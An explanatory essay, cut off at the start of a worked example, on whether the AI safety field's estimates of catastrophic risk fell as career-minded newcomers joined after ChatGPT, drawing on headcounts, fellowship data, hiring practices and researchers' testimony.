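# How the AI safety field's estimates of catastrophic risk changed as machine-learning academics and lab staff joined after 2022

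## The claim and its premises

The AI safety field consists of people whose main work is reducing severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, through technical research, policy work or advocacy. It was small and obscure until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it has grown quickly since. Many of its members believe that AI could cause human extinction or something about as bad, and researchers have surveyed them several times about how likely they think this is.

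Some observers suspect that the AI safety field's growth has lowered its average estimate of catastrophic risk. In their view, early members joined because they were already frightened, whereas many newcomers joined for a career, out of academic interest or to work on policy, and are less frightened. The average would then fall without anyone changing their mind. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims about who joined, why they joined and what they believe, and some of these could be true while others are false.

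### P(doom), and why the field's estimates run high

Such an estimate is usually called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The term came from the online rationalist community, whose members like to quantify their beliefs, and newspapers picked it up in 2023. Stated values cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, gives more than 95%, while Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, gives less than 0.01%. Some surveys instead use the term "existential catastrophe", meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. This can include futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control.

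An estimate of catastrophic risk can depend as much on how the question is worded as on who answers it. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then spending a year on safety research at OpenAI, gave a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. In the same essay, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause this century far above 2%, and he expected AI to play some part in it because AI would play some part in everything. He would have given very different answers to these two questions, though both sound like p(doom). Two surveys with different wording can therefore show a shift in estimates even if respondents' views have not changed.

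Safety researchers tend to give higher estimates of catastrophic risk than ML academics (university researchers in machine learning, whether or not they work on safety) and lab staff (employees of the companies that build the most advanced models), the two professions closest to them. Part of the gap may come from an entry filter, meaning the degree to which people with high risk estimates are more likely than others to join the field. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to spend a career on it. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared surveys of safety researchers to surveys that ask philosophers of religion whether God exists. Believers are common in that specialty partly because belief draws people to it, so surveying them is a poor way to learn what philosophers in general believe.

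The field's estimates could be right even if an entry filter shaped them. In another discussion on the same forum, *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one participant argued that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become safety experts. Another replied that selection "cuts both ways", and that the career offered little money or status. Those low rewards would also have made the filter strong, since few people had any reason to join except a conviction that the risk was serious. If pay and prestige rise, the filter should weaken.

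Belonging to the field may also raise people's estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the safety community is insular and that a high p(doom) has become "a way to signal one's identity and commitment to the cause". They also suspect that estimates mostly reflect people's prior beliefs, because there is so little evidence that could change them. They point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other and few changed their minds. If that is typical, a field's average estimate depends heavily on who joins it. A more charitable explanation for higher estimates within the field is that people who have studied a danger for years know more about it than others do.

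### The field before ChatGPT

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, mostly outside universities. Philanthropy paid for much of it, above all Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement's student clubs supplied many recruits. OpenAI and DeepMind also employed safety researchers, so the field never relied entirely on charity. *Prometheus's Shortform*, written under a pseudonym, shows the kind of person who joined. Prometheus had planned since 2015 to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and in autumn 2022 left a cybersecurity job to live on a grant and retrain. Prometheus was drawn to the cause because it was enormously important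 and almost nobody had heard of it. ChatGPT came out two months later, and before long safety organisations were rejecting Prometheus's applications and explaining that each post drew 400 to 700 applicants.

### The five premises

The claim divides people into two entry cohorts, an entry cohort being everyone who joined the field in the same period, here before or after the end of 2022. Set out in order, it runs:

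1. Before the end of 2022, a high estimate of the risk was a main reason to join the field.
2. Most of today's members joined later.
3. Many of these later members joined for other reasons.
4. Their estimates are lower than those of the earlier cohort.
5. The field's distribution of estimates has therefore moved down, and later surveys show it.

Testimony about motives bears on the first premise. It is most useful when people recorded it at the time, in a grant application or a course survey, because their current beliefs affect how they remember their reasons for choosing a job. Risk estimates help if they date from the moment of joining. An estimate from someone five years into the job could reflect the filter or the influence of worried colleagues. With estimates from the time of joining, a strong filter would appear as a gap between those who joined and those who stayed out, within the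 same source population (the larger group that entrants come from, such as authors at machine-learning conferences).

If nobody leaves, newcomers outnumber veterans once the field has more than doubled in size. Whether they are now the majority depends on who counts as part of the field. Many employers call training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests safety work, but an engineer who does it may never have thought much about extinction. Counting such engineers makes the field look larger, newer and probably less worried, even if nobody's views have changed.

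Finding out why people have joined since 2022 again requires their own testimony, which is hard to interpret because people can have several motives. A person can put the risk at 30% and also want an interesting, well-paid job, so evidence that newcomers care about their careers would not establish that their estimates are low. The people who apply may also differ from those who are hired. An organisation with 500 applications for one post can pick the candidates who worry most about the risk, restoring much of the selection for worried people that pay and prestige had weakened.

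To compare the cohorts' beliefs directly, a survey would have to ask each respondent for both a probability of catastrophe and the year they entered the field. Surveys that compare professions are easier to find. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for example, compares safety researchers with academics and people in industry. Such a comparison shows what newcomers believe only if they are typical of the professions they came from, and they may well not be. A machine-learning professor who moves into safety is probably more worried than colleagues who don't. Interviews add detail but have their own selection problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on 17 interviews, found more opposition than the interviewer had expected to the field's standard views, including the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Yet everyone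 interviewed was already somewhat convinced of existential risk. A person can also doubt that takeover is the main threat and still have a high p(doom) for other reasons.

Testing the last premise requires surveys that repeat the same question and choose respondents in the same way. Even a clear fall in the average would not establish the cause. It could be a composition effect, in which the average changes because the group's membership does, or within-person change, in which members revise their own estimates. Surveying the same people repeatedly can distinguish the two, and recording when respondents joined the field can at least help. The first four premises do not guarantee the last, because the average could still rise if veterans became alarmed enough at what they were seeing.

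### A lower average, fewer pessimists and growing optimism

People who say that the field has "become less doomy" may mean that its average estimate has fallen, that fewer of its members have high estimates, or that individuals have grown more optimistic. The first can happen without the other two. Suppose that in a field of 100 people, 40 put the risk at 50% and 60 put it at 10%, for an average of 26%. Then 300 people join, of whom 30 put it at 50% and 270 put it at 5%. If nobody changes their estimate, the average falls to about 14%, while the number of people at 50% rises from 40 to 70.

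| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 400 |
| Average estimate | 26% | about 14% |
| Median estimate | 10% | 5% |
| Members who say 50% | 40 | 70 |
| Their share of the field | 40% | 17.5% |

The average has almost halved, although nobody has become more optimistic. The pessimists are a smaller share of the field, but there are more of them, which matters for estimating how many people would sign an open letter or staff a campaign. Suppose next that the 60 milder veterans raise their estimates from 10% to 15%. The average is still only a little over 14%, far below where it started, even though every revised estimate has gone up.

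Real people do revise their estimates. Aaronson said 2% in 2023 and was giving a range of 5% to 50% by October 2026. The two figures may not describe quite the same outcome, but a newcomer who moves that far can partly reverse the effect their arrival had on the average.

### Who has made the claim, and who has disputed it

The argument is more often made in parts than in full. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who initiated the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a public warning about extinction, comes close to its third and fourth premises in *Diary of a Doomer*. Krueger recalls that few AI researchers ever took up safety out of intellectual curiosity alone. Researchers came to alignment from about 2020 because it helped get language models to follow instructions, and most of them were "not seriously engaged" with existential risk. Their default attitude was "of course there is an alignment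 problem, but it's not an existential risk". This is the memory of one well-placed participant, and it concerns AI researchers in general. Many of the people Krueger describes were making products work, so a strict definition of the safety field would exclude them, and they also arrived before ChatGPT.

Another account also raises a problem with the claim's timing. In November 2022, days before ChatGPT appeared, Aaronson's *Reform AI Alignment* half-jokingly divided the field into an "Orthodox" branch around Yudkowsky and a "Reform" branch that prefers to study existing systems, worries at least as much about human misuse of AI and expects a slow-moving crisis. He thought Reform already included "a large fraction of the AI safety researchers now working in academia and industry". If he was right, the milder outlook was common before the later cohort joined. Aaronson had started at OpenAI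 earlier that year, so he belongs to the earlier cohort despite his low risk estimate.

A milder outlook need not mean a low estimate of risk, however. None of the eight differences on Aaronson's list is a probability, and one reader replied that Reform people typically put the chance of extinction at 10–40%. Another reader, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that half the list misdescribed the Orthodox side. Paul Christiano, whose writings did much to turn the field towards practical work on existing kinds of AI, said in 2023 that there was about an even chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

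Two later critics make a related argument about what the field works on. John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), contends that recruitment and funding favour people who choose easy problems, because they have results to show. In one of his examples, which does concern belief, the head of an AI company consults two safety thinkers. One considers alignment incompatible with a race to build powerful AI, the other leaves some room for racing, and the company adopts the second one's outlook. A reviewer who rejected most of the essay still agreed that the labs give people incentives to think alignment is easy. *What just happened?* (2026), by a former OpenAI researcher, praises the earliest alignment researchers as unusually earnest about their effect on the world, which fits the first premise. But it mainly criticises how such people came to justify building more capable systems,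 and the main figures it discusses joined long before 2022. Neither essay measures anyone's p(doom).

Krueger also gives the strongest testimony against the fourth premise. Starting in 2021, and more so in 2022, AI professors with careers at least as long as his began to approach him with serious worries about human extinction and to ask what they should do. If the claim is right, ML academics should bring low estimates into the field, but these professors had become worried before they had done any safety work.

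## Who joined the field after 2022

Headcounts support the claim's second premise, that most of today's members joined after 2022, but the support is weaker than the totals make it look. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (full-time jobs, or part-time jobs that add up to one) in 2022, with about 300 in technical research and 100 in governance, policy and other non-technical work. His September 2025 estimate was about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. If everyone from 2022 had stayed, the other 700 would be newcomers.

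| | 2022 | 2025 | Newcomers' share if nobody left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 50% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 80% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 64% |

These shares would be higher if some of the original 400 had left. If a tenth of those remaining had left each year for three years, about 290 would still be in the field, and newcomers would make up 73% of it.

Newcomers are a majority of the field mainly because of growth in policy work. The number of technical researchers only doubled, which would make newcomers half of that group, and they are a majority there only because some veterans have left. A survey that reaches mostly technical researchers will therefore probably overrepresent veterans.

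### How solid the headcounts are

McAleese built his totals from lists of organisations. He checked each one's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he described as an intuitive guess at the number. Readers of the 2025 list found that one organisation appeared twice, and one reader estimated that dozens of others were missing. Someone who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25 full-time equivalents, thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged there. An academic pointed out that the method misses people who work on safety in ordinary university departments.

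Some of the apparent growth also comes from more complete counting. McAleese has said that the newer list includes more organisations. On that list, organisations that already existed in 2022 account for roughly 300 non-technical full-time equivalents, three times his total for that year. They had surely hired people since, but think tanks and university centres are unlikely to have tripled their staff in three years.

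A stricter test counts only the jobs at organisations that started in 2023 or later, which make up about 430 of the 1,100, or 39%. That would be the newcomers' share if the older organisations had neither grown nor replaced anyone, which is hard to believe of a company like Anthropic. But not everyone at a new organisation is new to the field. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. The true share is therefore uncertain, but modest hiring and turnover at the older organisations would take it past half.

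The careers charity 80,000 Hours also estimated about 400 full-time equivalents for 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000, in *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023). This figure isn't independent of McAleese's, because it combined three estimates, one of them adapted from McAleese's. Two of the three were near 350, and the third, which made an allowance for relevant academic work, was 680. The charity also guessed that another 800 people worked in supporting roles, with an interval of 2 to 2,357. Counting those people in 2022 but not in 2025 would make the field appear to have shrunk.

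Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026. The closest figure is Qureshi's (2026) rough estimate, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, also for 80,000 Hours, that "a few thousand people" work on the most important risks. Qureshi thinks 1,100 is probably an undercount because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also puts the number working on misalignment alone in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. The wider definition would have included more people in 2022 too, so a larger field today doesn't necessarily mean a larger share of newcomers. If the field had 1,000 people then and has 3,000 now, newcomers would make up two thirds of it, close to McAleese's 64%.

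### Three borderline cases

Membership of the field depends on a person's main work, and many contributors fall near the boundary. For example, a headcount should exclude a machine-learning professor who mainly works on something else but has written one paper on adversarial robustness, the ability of a model to withstand inputs designed to fool it. Studies of the research literature may well include that professor. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify nearly 56,000 conference papers and counted adversarial robustness as a branch of safety. It was the largest branch from 2020 to 2022. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers under a narrower definition and put robustness work on narrow or already deployed models in a separate category called reliability.

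Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 9,634 people who had published on safety, but not on AI ethics, at 12 conferences since 2020. Only 1,233 of them had two or more papers among those collected. Requiring a second paper therefore excludes 87% of the group, including some people who belong in the field, such as a doctoral student whose first safety paper has just come out.

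A lab's safeguards team builds the filters that stop a chatbot from helping with dangerous requests. An engineer on that team belongs in the field if they work on filters against biological weapons, which are a severe risk, but not if they spend their days on spam and fraud. The job title and manager may be the same in both cases. McAleese tried to count teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. 80,000 Hours left out engineers who build systems that safety researchers might use but that have some other main purpose. Someone outside the company would struggle to place a safeguards engineer under either rule.

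Civil servants at AI security institutes are similarly hard to classify, because their employer is a poor guide to whether they should count as part of the field. Someone who tests whether a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon clearly belongs. A colleague who organises recruitment has what 80,000 Hours would call a complementary role, and one who writes briefings on AI in general may spend only a few days a month on severe risks.

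These choices affect the newcomers' share of the field as well as its total size. The institutes didn't exist before 2023, so including all their staff raises that share. Including every robustness researcher may lower it, because robustness research was well established before ChatGPT.

### Machine-learning academics

Safety research has grown quickly at the main machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 48 safety papers at the three largest, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, in 2022, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count is already 999, without NeurIPS. Safety's share of accepted papers has risen from 1.0% to 8.3% since 2022. Silva found a similar rise across ten conferences, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

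Although these are counts of papers, higher productivity among a small group is unlikely to explain much of the growth, even with AI to help with the writing. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that most of the growth in computer science papers between 2022 and 2025 came from additional authors, with only a modest rise in papers per author. The finding covers the whole discipline, but it would be odd if a topic that grew so much faster had drawn in fewer new people.

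Most of the new authors seem to come from outside the community that built the field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a connection to a safety organisation or funder that *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* tracks. By 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had one, or 16%. The 16% figure understates the older community's role, partly because the search missed about a tenth of affiliations, but more because the analysis leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where dedicated safety organisations publish much of their work. Even so, the older community would have to be several times more active in those places to match the outsiders' output.

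The growth looks much less dramatic under a broad enough definition of safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, reported in *Still a drop in the bucket* that safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2% of AI research. The country tables in its *AI safety* list 11,829 articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, several times the number of safety papers from all countries in the conference studies. American output grew by only 66% over that period, while China's grew by 365% and India's by 1,481%. The second premise, that most of the field's researchers are newcomers, might therefore fail for American academics, because output that less than doubled doesn't guarantee a majority of newcomers. The premise would be much more likely to hold in China and India, far from the grant-makers and student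 clubs that supplied the field's earlier recruits.

### Lab safety teams

The companies don't publish yearly figures for the size of their safety teams. McAleese's 2025 list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, together about a seventh of his technical total. In 2022 he estimated 10 each at DeepMind and OpenAI. Readers found the 2025 numbers surprisingly small, and one thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people.

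The companies as a whole have grown much faster. According to The Information, a technology news site, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 in a year soon after ChatGPT's release, while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770. At the end of that year, at least 215 of Anthropic's 300 staff (72%) had been there for less than twelve months. If its safety teams hired at a similar pace, most of their members also arrived after 2022, though some will have come from other safety organisations and so were not new to the field.

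How much lab staff have added to the field depends on which jobs count as AI safety. If only alignment and interpretability researchers count, the labs supply perhaps a hundred people. Including everyone who works on safeguards, security and usage policy could plausibly multiply that number several times, and most of the people added would be recent hires because the companies are so young.

### Government institutes and policy bodies

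Government institutes are the only stream made up entirely of jobs created since 2022. McAleese lists 75 full-time equivalents at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for a total of 135, or about 12% of the field. The UK figure is certainly too low for today, since the institute reports more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. The European figure may be too high, because the office also enforces rules that have little to do with catastrophe.

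Think tanks and advocacy groups have grown too. McAleese found about 45 researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as an interest in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Anyone can add the label to their profile, and it covers topics from copyright to nuclear weapons, so the increase is a better measure of the popularity of AI governance than of the number of people working on severe risks. His list also includes new campaign groups such as PauseAI, with 20 full-time equivalents, and ControlAI, with 10. He counts their staff in the same non-technical total as civil servants, although joining a campaign to halt AI development is a rather different choice from taking a government post.

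### Fellowship graduates

Fellowships, which pay people to do supervised research for a few months, are now a common way into the field. MATS, one of the most prestigious, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme (MATS 2026). It takes about 120 fellows at a time (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*), or roughly one applicant in 18. With the fellowship it announced for autumn 2026, MATS is moving to three programmes a year. At the same size, these would produce about 360 fellows a year, more than McAleese's count of all technical researchers in 2022.

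There are many other programmes, and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's among them. One estimate from spring 2026 was that technical fellowships would have 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, about twice as many people as McAleese found in the whole field.

That figure can't simply be added to the field's size. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship, so the totals count some people twice. Other graduates leave for ordinary technology jobs. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but less selective programmes may do worse. Clay's data can't reliably show how many graduates stay in the field, because they cover only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn,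 and those who left have less reason to mention it.

The streams also overlap. A doctoral student who publishes a safety paper, spends a summer at MATS and then takes a job at the AI Security Institute would be counted in three sets of figures. Still, if even half of 2,000 graduates in the class of 2026 found safety jobs, there would be nearly as many of them as McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier.

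## Why people joined: conviction, career, academic interest and policy work

Hardly anyone has directly measured why people joined the AI safety field, so most claims about their motives are inferred from pay, hiring criteria and career paths. The evidence suggests that conviction about the risk was common among early members, roughly as the first premise requires. The third premise is that many later members joined for other reasons. Those reasons have clearly become stronger, but we have only anecdotes about how many people joined because of them.

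### A test for prior conviction

A person has prior conviction if the risk alone would have led them to join the field, even at lower pay and prestige. Prometheus, who left a cybersecurity job to live on a grant, clearly passes this test. An engineer who joins a lab's safeguards team for the salary, then becomes frightened after a year of testing models, may give the same risk estimate as Prometheus. But the engineer's estimate came from doing the job, so it can't explain why they took it.

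Many people have mixed motives, and whether they join depends on how much lower the pay is. Someone might accept two thirds of a technology company's salary to work on safety, but not one third.

Prior conviction doesn't require a high estimate. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% may still think it the most important problem, since everyone's life is at stake. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety team, was working on alignment years before ChatGPT. Yet in December 2025 he told Robert Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he expects researchers to see problems coming and that they can already work on the underlying challenges. If many early members thought like this, they had the conviction described in the first premise but not the high estimates.

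The test is also easier to apply to early members, because those who lived on small grants showed that they would work for little. A researcher who joined in 2026 on a large salary might have been just as willing, but never had to choose. Higher pay makes conviction harder to detect, which could easily be mistaken for a decline in conviction.

### Motives before ChatGPT

Application forms provide the best evidence recorded at the time of why people joined. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that grew out of reading groups at Cambridge, launched its first AI safety course in 2022. Of 342 participants whose careers the organisers later traced, 18 were working on safety when they applied and 123 were by early 2024. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said on their forms that they wanted to work in the field, and the other 20 had expressed no interest.

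So about four fifths of these recruits had intended to join before ChatGPT made the field famous. But the forms recorded their plans, and people can plan to work on safety for reasons other than fear. The recruits are also hard to sort into the two entry cohorts. Many of the 105 probably started work in 2023 or later, which puts them in the later cohort even though they had decided to join earlier.

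Early recruits cared about their careers too. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, a charity that helped people enter the field, surveyed people interested in AI safety. The organiser guessed that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos on the subject. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that, when asked what would help them, the 89 respondents from industry were much more interested than the 31 academics in jobs, internships, fellowships and "signaling value", meaning something that would impress an employer. This is only weak evidence of careerism, because someone who is very afraid of AI would also need a job to work on the problem.

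Social reasons are harder to document. 80,000 Hours had long recommended AI safety as one of the most valuable careers, so a student in an effective altruism club could win the respect of friends by choosing work that outsiders thought eccentric. This probably influenced some people, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

Some early jobs, notably those at the AI companies, were well paid. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), reducing large-scale risks was an important motivation for founding all three leading companies. That is evidence about the founders' motives, but the people they hired could have come for the salary or the research.

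Academics who had not yet moved into safety seem to have weighed the decision differently. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) drew on interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Vael Gates presented each of them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Gates then asked 55 of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, 13 were interested, 35 were not, and four gave no clear answer.

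Researchers who accepted the arguments were not noticeably more willing to work on alignment. Their willingness seemed to depend more on whether they were free to take on a new project and whether alignment was close enough to their existing work. Those who were interested mostly wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. By contrast, the three who already worked on alignment all accepted both arguments and expected very capable AI within 50 years.

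This pattern fits the claim well. A few convinced academics had already moved, and a larger group might follow once safety offered problems that resembled their own. But three people are very few, and Gates tended not to ask those who had rejected the arguments, which would partly hide any link between belief and willingness. Gates has also said that very few people replied to the invitations, which biased the sample. Stated interest was also a poor guide to behaviour. Five or six months later, 12 of the 82 researchers who answered a follow-up email said the interview had led them to do something new at work, and none of the 12 had said they were interested in alignment research.

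### Surveys of recent trainees

Courses and fellowships often survey their participants, but mostly to find out whether the programme worked. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for safety research, surveyed all 29 participants in its seventh round, in early 2026. On average, they rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at 8.3 out of 10 before the course and 8.7 after it. Participants in the fifth and sixth rounds had started at 7.9 and 7.7, so commitment on arrival has not fallen over these rounds. But participants could be confident for many reasons, including good job prospects.

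ARENA also asked participants to name the most valuable thing they had gained. Their answers contained 46 points, of which 14 concerned skills, 12 personal connections, 12 the confidence to take on safety work and 6 career prospects. One participant described AI safety as "the most important and most interesting area" for their expertise. Importance and interest evidently both motivated this person, but a survey that asked for a single main reason would record only one of them.

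MATS received answers from 123 former fellows in 2025. When they explained how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These answers explain why someone would want a fellowship, but not why they would want to work on AI safety. Successful alumni were also probably more likely to reply.

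Accounts of what MATS fellows believe are anecdotal. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has said that half the people finishing a MATS programme couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. A researcher who took part in both 2023 and 2025 thought this was partly true. The researcher had met fellows who seemed never to have considered the question, but thought that most were very concerned and that few in either year were intensely focused on existential risk. Both programmes took place after ChatGPT's release, so comparing them can't show how fellows differed from people who joined the field earlier.

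Fellows' later work is better evidence that they care about safety in some way. By MATS's own data, alumni working on safety outnumber those working on AI capabilities by about eight to one. Many of those working on safety could presumably have earned as much in capabilities work. Still, some may simply prefer safety research, and others may have found that a safety fellowship was most useful for getting a safety job.

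### What employers and fellowships select for

The mix of motives among newcomers also depends on which applicants get in. MATS wants people who work on safety "for the right reasons", and in 2026 it tried to check for this by asking applicants to rank risks from AI. It scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divided 2,199 applicants into fifths by score and counted how many in each fifth were on at least one research group's list of preferred candidates.

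| Applicants, by score | Average score | Share listed by a research group |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants with scores in the highest fifth were four times as likely to make a list as those in the lowest. Selection therefore raised the average score from about 69 among all applicants to about 77 among those listed. But applicants in the two lowest fifths still made up about a fifth of those listed. The score is also a poor measure of motive, because an applicant can learn the expected ranking without believing it, and people who know the field well may simply be better researchers.

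In its early years, MATS said its ideal applicant would have strong motivation to pursue alignment research, "particularly to reduce global catastrophic risk". For 2026, it asked for strong motivation to pursue a career in AI safety research and didn't mention catastrophic risk. The change could reflect a broader view of who is useful, or it could just be an edit for length. ARENA still makes a person's likelihood of pursuing safety, rather than general AI development, one of its two main criteria, and it advertises mostly where people already know about the field.

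Labs place less emphasis on motive in their advertisements. *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, an Anthropic job advertisement, listed six requirements. Five concerned experience, knowledge or ways of working, and the last was to "care about the impacts of AI", which someone worried only about bias in chatbots could meet. In 2025 Google DeepMind encouraged strong software engineers with some machine-learning background to apply to its safety team. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, described that team's aim as reducing existential risks but said they wanted "excellent people" and had no one "type" in mind. A job description can still discourage sceptics without an explicit test. Anthropic presents its alignment work as research on risks from powerful future systems, and someone who thinks those risks are imaginary may well look elsewhere.

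At the end of 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they wanted in recruits. They valued a recommendation from a trusted colleague above any other evidence in an applicant's favour. Safety organisations have few senior people to train juniors, so they prefer candidates who have already worked with someone they know. This may unintentionally preserve some of the field's earlier selection for people worried about catastrophe. If most established researchers have that worry, the people they recommend probably do too.

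That mechanism is much weaker for some jobs inside the labs. MATS found that AI companies usually transfer engineers from other teams to fill the roles that put safety measures into products. These engineers know the company's systems, and many may have had no particular interest in safety before the transfer. If they count as part of the field, they are probably the clearest example of people who joined without being convinced of the risks beforehand.

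In the same interviews, employers hiring for governance roles wanted people who had worked in government, could explain technical matters to non-experts and would accept partial victories. A civil servant with those skills might join an AI security institute because it was the most interesting job available, because a minister had made AI a priority, or because they had wanted such a job since reading about extinction risk as a student. The field has grown most in policy and other non-technical work, but the trainee surveys mainly cover technical researchers, so there is least evidence about the motives of the largest group of newcomers.

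### Pay, grants and standing

AI safety jobs can now pay very well. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year, which would attract most people whether or not they were especially worried about extinction. But a candidate good enough to get the job could probably earn a similar amount building more capable models, so the salary better explains why they work at an AI company than why they chose its safety team.

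Fellowships pay much less. For its 12-week summer 2026 programme, MATS gave each fellow $15,000, a $12,000 computing budget, and free housing and meals. MATS says the stipend for its winter 2027 programme is $6,400 a month, which is nearly a fifth more per month. At that rate, a full year would pay about $77,000, which is a lot for a student but less than many experienced software engineers earn. Someone who hoped to move on to a lab might accept the pay cut to improve their chances, whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

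It has also become easier to try working in the field. BlueDot Impact trained 400 people in 2022 and 3,500 in 2024, and gives a figure of more than 10,000 for 2026. It has raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants. Academics no longer have to give up conventional publishing to work on safety, because the main machine-learning conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year. A professor can add one safety project to an existing research programme, which is close to what Gates's interviewees said they would need.

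The field's public standing has improved less evenly. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has interviewed researchers at the leading labs at length and off the record, told Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" had become an insult in Silicon Valley. Sun thinks the label discourages impressionable young people from working on safety. If so, those who join despite it may be unusually convinced, or may prefer to describe their work without mentioning doom. Sun thinks technical safety research has suffered less from the stigma, partly because respected pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the danger.

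Sun's interviews also show that a person's job can reveal little about their beliefs. Some lab researchers thought there was a chance that their technology would kill everyone and were building it anyway. Their reasons included optimism about what AI could do for humanity, a belief that the technology was inevitable and a wish to secure their own future before automation took other people's jobs. Sun interviewed researchers at AI companies in general, and safety staff might answer differently. But given that these researchers worked on capabilities despite the risk they saw, people can surely also work on safety without much fear of extinction.

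### Senior academics who became worried

Some people joined after 2022 because their own estimates had risen. The best-known examples are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. At the end of 2024 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades at 10% to 20%.

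Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had taken some interest in AI's social effects for years but had assumed human-level AI was probably decades off. ChatGPT convinced him it could be much closer. He redirected his research towards safety and in 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer kinds of AI.

Both men pass the test for prior conviction more clearly than most early members do. They were already among the most celebrated scientists in their field, and Hinton gave up a job at one of the world's richest companies. LeCun saw the same technical progress, remained unworried and stayed out. Among these three, at least, alarm determined who joined after 2022 much as it had before, but some of the researchers the field could draw on had become more alarmed.

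Three famous cases don't show how common this was. Krueger remembers other worried professors, which suggests that Hinton and Bengio were not alone, but nobody has counted such converts or compared their number with that of people who came for a salary or an interesting problem. The two groups may also be connected, because scientists of Hinton's and Bengio's stature made the subject more respectable when they took it up, and so easier for much less worried people to join.

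## How a weaker entry filter would change the distribution

How far newcomers would have lowered the field's average estimate depends on how strong the entry filter was before ChatGPT and how much of it survived. Nobody has measured either, so the example below uses invented numbers to show how a weaker filter would change survey results. It starts from a source population and works out who joins, whereas the earlier example, of a field growing from 100 people to 400, assumed that newcomers were less worried.

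### An invented field

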